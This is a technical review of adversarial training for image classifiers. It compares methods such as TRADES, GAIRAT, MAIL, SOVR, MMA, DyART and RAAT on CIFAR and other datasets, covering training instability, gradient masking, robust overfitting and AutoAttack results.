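Dong and colleagues tried to get plain adversarial training to converge on random labels by changing one setting at a time. Larger networks, single-step attacks, other optimisers and other learning-rate schedules all failed. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also failed, which suggests that the problem was not simply steps too large for the kinks in the loss. Only a smaller perturbation budget worked, with training converging at 1 pixel unit but not at 2 or more.

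Their most informative control keeps cross-entropy and adds the clean points:

(1 − γ) × clean cross-entropy + γ × worst-case cross-entropy,

where γ rises gradually from 0 to 1. With this loss, training converged on random labels. At γ = 1 the loss is exactly that of plain adversarial training, so neither cross-entropy nor the min-max objective had made the labels impossible to fit. The failure depended on starting from untrained weights with perturbed points alone.

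Starting with clean points makes the early gradients steadier, but it also makes the early task easier, so the control does not show that unstable gradients were the reason. The budget schedules of Liu and colleagues have both effects too. To test whether cross-entropy itself is to blame, one would have to train on perturbed points alone with a different loss and see whether training converged. Dong and colleagues varied the network, attack, optimiser and budget in their controls, but did not make this comparison.

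Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, give another reason why TRADES might be easier to optimise. With two classes and β = 1, the TRADES loss is never higher than the loss of plain adversarial training when the perturbed point is harder to classify than the clean one. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.8 at the clean point and 0.4 at the perturbed point. Plain adversarial training has a loss of 0.916, while TRADES has a clean loss of 0.223 and a penalty of 0.335, for a total of 0.558. But Dong and colleagues used β = 6, which would raise the TRADES loss in this example to 2.232. A lower loss also isn't necessarily easier to minimise, so this argument doesn't explain the result on random labels.

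### When TRADES becomes unstable

TRADES training can also be unstable. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs. Some of the networks looked more robust than the others under PGD but were much less robust under AutoAttack.

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
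|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Someone choosing between these two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the one that is half as robust. Square Attack uses no gradients and should normally be weaker than PGD. When it fools the network much more often than PGD does, PGD is probably not getting useful gradients from the network, a fault known as gradient masking. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many runs out of ten were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

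| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With batches of 128 and β = 3, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable even at the lower rate. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three runs at β = 3 were unstable.

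Comparing two attacks at the end of training is too late to save a run, so Li and colleagues also tracked the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the loss could rise if PGD moved from its final point to another within the budget. A value near zero means PGD has almost converged. In an unstable run, FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy hardly changed. At about the same time, accuracy on the perturbed training images jumped and sometimes exceeded accuracy on the clean ones. An effective attack should not make images easier to classify, so the network had apparently learned to defeat the training attack instead of becoming robust.

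Li and colleagues then examined the epoch in which one run became unstable. In several batches the gradient of the TRADES penalty spiked, and the direction of the full gradient changed sharply from one update to the next. The gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. Some runs recovered on their own after one large update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever FOSC passed a threshold. On the seeds that had been unstable, mean AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as in regular runs.

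The experiment with random labels suggests that fitting the clean points may help a network start learning, but this does not keep TRADES stable later. A lower β gives the clean cross-entropy more influence, and it made instability more common. The training loss also behaves differently in the two failures. Plain adversarial training on random labels could not lower its loss, whereas an unstable TRADES run lowers its loss by making the training attack ineffective.

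### Robust overfitting is a different failure

In robust overfitting, the optimiser keeps reducing the worst-case loss on the training images while robust accuracy on test images declines. Robey and colleagues attributed this to the attacker's objective. Both Dong and colleagues and the study of cross-class features below credit Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) with identifying the problem.

Dong and colleagues measured the decline over three runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between the best and the last checkpoint, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.9% to 41.6% with plain adversarial training and from 48.9% to 46.7% with TRADES. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases. We would not expect this pattern from unstable gradients, because they should make the training images harder to fit.

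They attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which train the network to assign a probability of 1 to the true class on every perturbed image. This target may be unreasonable for some images, but the network eventually memorises them anyway. As evidence, they report that overfitting disappeared at small perturbation budgets, and that the images with the highest worst-case loss were largely the same for two networks trained from different seeds. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means identical orderings. Penalising departures from the network's averaged past predictions reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 6.2 points to 1.0. This fits the explanation, but a penalty that discourages overconfidence could also help for other reasons.

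Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that networks first learn features that several classes share and later stop using them. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals. But wheels on a car also raise the score for "truck", which increases the cross-entropy under a one-hot label. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof.

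To measure how much classes share features, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each feature in the next-to-last layer contributed to the true class's logit on perturbed test images. They averaged these contributions within each class, compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity and added up the positive values. A higher total means more sharing. The results are for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a perturbation budget of 8 pixel units.

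| Checkpoint | Feature sharing | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Feature sharing and robust accuracy rose and fell together. With a budget of 16, both dropped less after the peak, sharing from 17.5 to 8.4 and robust accuracy from 31.3% to 28.1%. But the last checkpoint in the table is more robust than the network at epoch 10, despite much less feature sharing, so feature sharing isn't enough to predict robustness. The correlation also doesn't establish that losing shared features caused the decline.

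The supporting theory does not use cross-entropy. It considers a linear classifier for three classes, trained to maximise the average gap between the true score and the highest rival score under attack, with a penalty on large weights. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other classes. The features present in an image have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest are zero. If w₁ is the weight on a class's own feature and w₂ the weight on shared ones, the true class leads rival j after the attack by

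w₁(E − 2ε) + w₂(C_j − 2ε).

E is the class's own feature, and C_j is the feature it shares with the other rival. Wei and colleagues prove that training sets w₂, the weight on the shared features, to zero above a certain budget, while w₁, the weight on the class's own feature, stays positive for any budget below μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, w₂ reaches zero at a budget of about 0.36.

Their second theorem states that shared features still help, because increasing w₂ up to w₁ makes the true class more likely to outscore a rival. At a budget of 0.4 in this example, the chance of beating one given rival rises from 66% to 71%. But a robust prediction requires the true class to beat both rivals, and the chance of that falls from 66% to about 57%. Dropping the shared features therefore improves robust accuracy in this example. The theory shows how an attack can suppress these features, but not that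 losing them reduces robust accuracy.

### Is closeness to the boundary part of the cause?

Liu et al. and Dong et al. tracked gradients but did not measure the training points' distance from the decision boundary in the same runs. Xu et al. measured how individual images moved relative to the boundary, but not how stable the gradients were. The link between closeness to the boundary and unstable gradients is therefore an inference from these studies.

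The inference has some mathematical support. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)∇_θφ, where φ is the logit margin at the perturbed point. Suppose two perturbations x′ and x″ of the same image tie for the highest loss. They must give the true class the same probability p, so when the attack switches from one to the other, the gradient changes by

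(1 − p) ‖∇_θφ(x′) − ∇_θφ(x″)‖.

If the perturbed points are confidently correct, with p = 0.99, the update includes only 1% of the difference between the two margin gradients. It includes 50% at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, and 90% for badly misclassified points with p = 0.1. Perturbed points near the boundary can therefore make the gradient jump much more than confidently correct ones, and badly misclassified points can make it jump even more.

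Gradient measurements at the initial weights also count against a simple link between closeness to the boundary and unstable gradients. Dong and colleagues compared plain adversarial training, TRADES and clean cross-entropy on the same untrained network. The clean images were therefore equally close to the boundary in all three cases, but only the gradient of plain adversarial training changed abruptly.

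## Does reweighting or replacing cross-entropy help?

If cross-entropy handles points near the decision boundary badly, changing the loss on those points should make networks more robust. Researchers have tried giving these points more weight, using a different loss on them, increasing their input margins directly and perturbing them less. Under AutoAttack, networks trained with more weight on these points are far less robust than those from plain adversarial training. The more successful changes raise robust accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

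### Giving more weight to points near the boundary

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) and MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning) keep cross-entropy but make it count more for training points that seem close to the boundary. Each point n has a weight w_n. Up to a constant factor, the model minimises

Σ w_n L(θ, x′_n, y_n) / Σ w_n,

where x′_n is the perturbed version of the point.

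GAIRAT uses the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction as a stand-in for distance. If this number is κ_n and PGD takes T steps in all, the weight is

w_n = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ_n/T))],

where λ is a setting that shifts the weights up or down. With λ = 0 and T = 10, a point that PGD fools in three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one that takes seven steps has a weight of 0.02.

MAIL uses the probabilities at the perturbed point. It subtracts the highest wrong-class probability from that of the true class, and the difference PM_n gives the weight

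w_n = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM_n − β))).

Here β sets where the weight falls to one half, and γ sets how sharply it falls.

Cross-entropy already gives more weight to points near the boundary through the factor 1 − p, and the new weights multiply that factor. Suppose one perturbed point is on the boundary, with two classes at probability 0.5 each, and another has probability 0.75 for the true class and 0.25 for the only other class. Plain cross-entropy gives the boundary point twice as much weight as the other. With γ = 10 and β = 0, MAIL gives it about 150 times as much.

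Kanai and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. Plain adversarial training had produced two groups of logit margins, but these methods produced a single, sharper peak near zero. The extra weight did not increase the logit margins of the difficult points, and the easy points lost their large margins because they now had so little weight.

AutoAttack accuracy was 48.0% for plain adversarial training, 39.6% for MAIL and 37.7% for GAIRAT. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap with a larger WideResNet, on which plain adversarial training reached 53.2% and GAIRAT 38.2%. When they applied MAIL's weights to TRADES, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.1%.

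Weaker attacks had hidden the problem. Kanai and colleagues found that most methods that emphasise important points looked better than plain adversarial training under 20-step PGD and under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. This may be because cross-entropy doesn't match classification error, and the mismatch can matter more often when logit margins are small. They cite earlier studies in which attacks that rescaled logits or AutoAttack exposed weaknesses in several of these methods.

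The failure of GAIRAT and MAIL is evidence against the idea that plain adversarial training simply gives too little weight to points near the boundary. A better measure of distance, or a different loss on the same points, might still work better.

### A loss that widens the gaps between scores

Kanai and colleagues replace cross-entropy on the difficult points with a one-vs-the-rest loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

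L_OVR = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ over k ≠ y of log(1 + exp(z_k)).

The loss falls as the true class's logit rises above zero and the other logits drop below zero. Unlike cross-entropy, it depends on the logits' actual values, not only on their differences. It is never lower than cross-entropy on the same logits.

Kanai and colleagues compare how fast the two losses widen the logit margin by studying a single point whose K logits all start at zero and can move freely. The logits follow gradient descent in continuous time t, with weight w on the loss.

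Under the one-vs-the-rest loss, each logit has its own logistic term. Once the true logit z_y is large, its gradient is about w exp(−z_y), so it grows like log(wt). Every other logit falls like −log(wt) for the same reason. The logit margin is therefore about 2 log(wt).

Under cross-entropy, all the logits share the factor 1 − p. When the logit margin m is large, this factor is about (K − 1)exp(−m) and the margin grows at about wK exp(−m), so the margin approaches log(Kwt). The ratio of the two margins tends to 2 as t increases, regardless of the weights and the number of classes.

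With ten classes and w = 1, the margins at t = 1,000 are about 13.8 for the one-vs-the-rest loss and 9.2 for cross-entropy, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the cross-entropy weight by five raises the cross-entropy margin only to 10.8, because in this model a larger weight has the same effect as a longer training run. This helps explain why GAIRAT and MAIL helped so little with the difficult points.

The model leaves out almost everything about a real network, where changing the weights to suit one image also changes the logits of others. Even so, when Kanai and colleagues ran adversarial training with each loss, the final ratio was 1.87 on CIFAR-10 and between 1.5 and 2 on other data sets.

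Doubling the logit margin does not necessarily make a model more robust, so Kanai and colleagues also counted the points whose logit margin was small relative to the steepness of the logits. Rescaling the logits does not change this count. Their method produced fewer such points than plain adversarial training, although the two were close on CIFAR-100. Rescaling therefore does not seem to explain all of the extra margin.

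The full method, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), sorts each batch by logit margin, then applies the new loss to the points with the smallest margins and cross-entropy to the rest. Applying the new loss to more points steadily increased the logit margins on CIFAR-10, but it also widened the gap between training and test robustness. Accuracy against AutoAttack was highest when 40% of each batch used the new loss. TSOVR combines the same idea with TRADES.

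The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8/255. All the networks are PreActResNet-18s except the WideResNet in the second column.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.0% | 51.9% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| SOVR | 49.4% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 24.3% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 23.2% |
| TSOVR | 49.8% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 24.6% |

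SOVR beat plain adversarial training on every data set, and Kanai and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant over three runs. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in each case. Both methods create perturbed points by maximising cross-entropy, so the improvement comes only from the loss that the model minimises. Using cross-entropy on the difficult points therefore seems to reduce robustness somewhat. On CIFAR-10, however, the new loss nearly doubled the logit margin, while SOVR gained little more than one point in robustness, which suggests that the logit margin was not the main limit.

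### Training at the boundary itself

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the method that Ding and colleagues proposed, uses the input margin. Instead of using one budget for every image, MMA looks for the shortest perturbation δ* that changes the prediction. Its objective is

min over θ of Σ over correct points of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ over wrong points of L(θ, x, y),

where d(x) is the input margin. A correctly classified point stops counting once its margin reaches d_max. On misclassified points, the model minimises cross-entropy in the usual way, with β setting the balance between the two groups.

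Gradient descent on this objective requires the gradient of the margin, which is awkward to compute because the boundary point x + δ* moves whenever the weights change. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the current boundary point is enough to increase the margin. Before the update, the logit margin at x + δ* is zero, and every shorter perturbation leaves the prediction correct. Lowering the loss at x + δ* makes the model predict the true class there. If δ* is the only shortest successful perturbation and the step is small, no shorter perturbation becomes successful, so the nearest boundary point moves farther away.

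In the same analysis, a fixed budget has a possible weakness. According to Ding and colleagues, plain adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin when the budget is smaller than the margin. When the budget is larger, it raises an upper bound instead, which does not guarantee that the margin grows. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a single update can reduce the margins of vulnerable images.

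MMA does not abandon cross-entropy in practice. Training directly on the logit margin was unstable, because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. Ding and colleagues therefore replace the highest wrong-class logit with a smooth version, which gives the loss

log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j) − z_y.

This equals log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of the true class. The smoothed boundary, where the loss is zero, is therefore the set of inputs with p = ½. The gradient of this loss points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy and is exactly twice as large on the smoothed boundary. MMA mainly changes which points the model trains on. The factor 1 − p is ½ for every point on that boundary, so badly misclassified perturbed points no longer dominate the update.

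Ding and colleagues reported that MMA had higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, averaged over several budgets. Later tests with AutoAttack don't support this. In Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, MMA had the highest clean accuracy, at 85.5%, but its robust accuracy was only 37.2%, about 11 points below plain adversarial training. Xu and colleagues found MMA behind at all five budgets they tested, so averaging over those budgets doesn't favour it either. Its robust accuracy was 74.2% against 79.1% at 2 pixel units, and 13.8% against 16.1% at 16 units.

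The theorem about growing margins applies to a single image whose nearest boundary point is located exactly. An update for one image can still reduce the margins of others, and a search that misses the nearest boundary point can make the model train on the wrong point.

### Penalising small input margins

Xu and colleagues designed DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) to reduce the conflict between images. Its loss is the average cross-entropy on clean images plus λ times the average of a cost h(R), where R is the input margin:

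h(R) = (1/α) exp(−αR) if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest at small margins. Shrinking the margin by one unit for an image close to the boundary therefore raises the loss more than adding one unit for an image farther away lowers it. Images with margins beyond the threshold r₀ do not contribute to the loss, so increasing their margins further does not reduce it.

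Using their formula for the speed of the boundary, Xu and colleagues derive the gradient of this cost:

∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) ∇_θφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖*,

where x̂ is the nearest boundary point and φ the logit margin. Unlike the expression in MMA, it also holds for the ℓ∞ norm. Finding x̂ exactly would take one backward pass through the network per class at every search step. DyART avoids this by using a smoothed boundary like the one in MMA, which needs only one pass per step. The smoothed boundary always lies between the image and the true boundary, and Xu and colleagues use a setting that keeps it closer to the true one than MMA's version.

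On a normally trained network, one step of plain adversarial training moved the boundary towards 29.2% of the images with margins below 4 pixel units, compared with 15.3% for one step of DyART. The share also stayed lower under DyART throughout a full training run.

The effect on robust accuracy was much smaller. The table gives AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
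|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.1% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 21.6% |

At the usual budget of 8 units, DyART scored 1.5 points higher than plain adversarial training and 0.4 points higher than TRADES. It also had higher clean accuracy than TRADES. When Xu and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, the gains at 8 units were 3.8 points over plain adversarial training and 0.7 over TRADES. On Tiny ImageNet, DyART reached 18.0%, compared with 16.5% for plain adversarial training.

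In the row with α = 0, every margin below the threshold has the same weight in the cost, so small margins get no priority. Robust accuracy at 8 units was no worse without this priority. Even α = 3 gives only a mild priority, because |h′(R)| falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, which is 16/255 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale that Xu and colleagues use. The improvement in this comparison therefore seems to come from using input margins at all, not from favouring the smallest ones.

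DyART is a stronger test of the diagnosis than SOVR because it uses cross-entropy only on clean images, not on perturbed points. If the loss on perturbed points were the main obstacle to robustness, we would expect a larger gain. However, DyART's search for the nearest boundary points is approximate. With the 20 search steps used in training, the points it found rarely met one of the conditions for being locally nearest, so a more accurate method might do better.

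DyART has its own training problems. It needs several epochs of ordinary training first, because margins exist only for correctly classified images. When Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 in that period, DyART sometimes drove clean accuracy very low and failed to train. They had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable on networks with batch normalisation. DyART also showed some robust overfitting. Unstable training and overfitting can therefore occur without cross-entropy on perturbed points.

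One training step on a batch of 128 images took 1,171 milliseconds with DyART's usual 20 search steps, about 2.2 times as long as the 531 milliseconds for plain adversarial training. Halving the search steps cut DyART's time to 743 milliseconds.

### Losses that are lowest at a finite score

Gao and colleagues' stationary-point loss reaches its minimum at a finite score. It placed the boundary better than cross-entropy did in an example with two line segments, but that example involved no image classifier and no attack.

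A network trained with a loss of this kind needs to be tested with an attack that uses a different objective. If a clean image is at the loss's minimum, the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels is zero. An attacker trying to increase the same loss then has no direction to follow from the clean image, and only a weak one nearby, even if the boundary is close. The network could appear robust for the same reason as the defences with enormous logits that Croce and Hein examined, so testing with AutoAttack is especially important.

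Nar and colleagues' loss on feature differences dates from 2019, the year before AutoAttack appeared, so the original experiments could not include it.

Limiting the scale of the weights, a related remedy, helped on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10 in Liu and Chan's tests of ordinary training. A finite optimum may likewise help place the boundary on simple data but do little for photographs.

### Perturbing the points near the boundary less

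GAIRAT and MAIL are based on the assumption that the points closest to the boundary matter most for robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) challenge this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They call a correctly classified training image a boundary sample if a perturbation of at most 0.8 pixel units, a tenth of the usual budget, can change its prediction. They train ResNet-18 networks with different perturbation sizes for these images and leave misclassified images unperturbed.

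Reducing the perturbation on boundary samples to 0.8 units, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust.

The two groups may differ greatly in size, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. In the adversarially trained WideResNet that Xu and colleagues tested, only about 7% of test images were correctly classified with a margin of 2 units or less, and even fewer would fall within 0.8 units. Changing the training for a small group of images will usually have less effect than changing it for nearly all the others. Reducing the perturbation on a random group of the same size would show whether closeness to the boundary makes a difference. The result does show that a model can remain robust without full-strength training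 on the closest points, which is hard to reconcile with giving those points nearly all the weight.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fully perturbed boundary samples contain few patterns that carry over to new images and mainly complicate the boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) makes the related claim that the perturbed images that still fool a robust network are already learned better than the ones that don't, if learning means perceiving an image consistently under perturbation. This is possible because an image close to the boundary can change class even when the network's internal response to it changes little.

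Wang and colleagues based a training method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training), on their experiment. It reduces the perturbation on boundary samples. It also makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or flipping, then perturbs both and blends them. The method penalises the network if its prediction for this blend differs from the blend of its predictions for the unperturbed copies.

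With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9% and clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7%, averaged over three runs. It did this while keeping cross-entropy as its main loss. On a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT reached 51.8% and TRADES 51.9%, so RAAT does not consistently outperform older methods.

### What else raises robust accuracy

Other changes to training affect robust accuracy as much as the loss does, and sometimes far more. The table compares several of them, using CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The figures come from Kanai and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues.

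| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SOVR instead of cross-entropy, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| DyART instead of plain adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| WideResNet-34-10 instead of PreActResNet-18, cross-entropy | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Perturbing the weights as well as the images, cross-entropy | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| Adding 10 million generated images, DyART | 54.7% | 63.9% |

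The last two rows each reflect more than one change. Kanai and colleagues used a different training set-up when they added adversarial weight perturbation, and Xu and colleagues trained for longer and with larger batches when they added images generated by a diffusion model. Still, the gain of about nine points from the Xu run is several times as large as the gains from changing the loss.

Better losses still help when more data is added. With one million generated images and a WideResNet-28-10, Kanai and colleagues measured 59.3% for plain adversarial training, 60.1% for TRADES and 60.9% for both SOVR and TSOVR. Plain adversarial training varied by about 0.9 points between runs, so the ordering is less certain than it was without the extra images. Even cross-entropy with generated images scored well above every result in the table above that lacked them.

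Averaging the network's weights over the course of training also helps. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on the PreActResNet-18, plain adversarial training with weight averaging had an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.9%, slightly above SOVR and far above MAIL, GAIRAT and MMA. The scores for those three match Kanai and colleagues' scores, so they are not independent confirmation.

The highest score in that comparison was 51.7%, from adding a version of RAAT to ReBAT, a method that already includes weight averaging. ReBAT alone scored 50.7%. The comparison used one fairly small architecture without the large sets of generated images, so its scores are well below the 63.9% that DyART reached with a larger network and more data.

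Changing the attacker's objective, as in BETA-AT, or gradually increasing the perturbation budget had effects about as modest as those of changing the loss.
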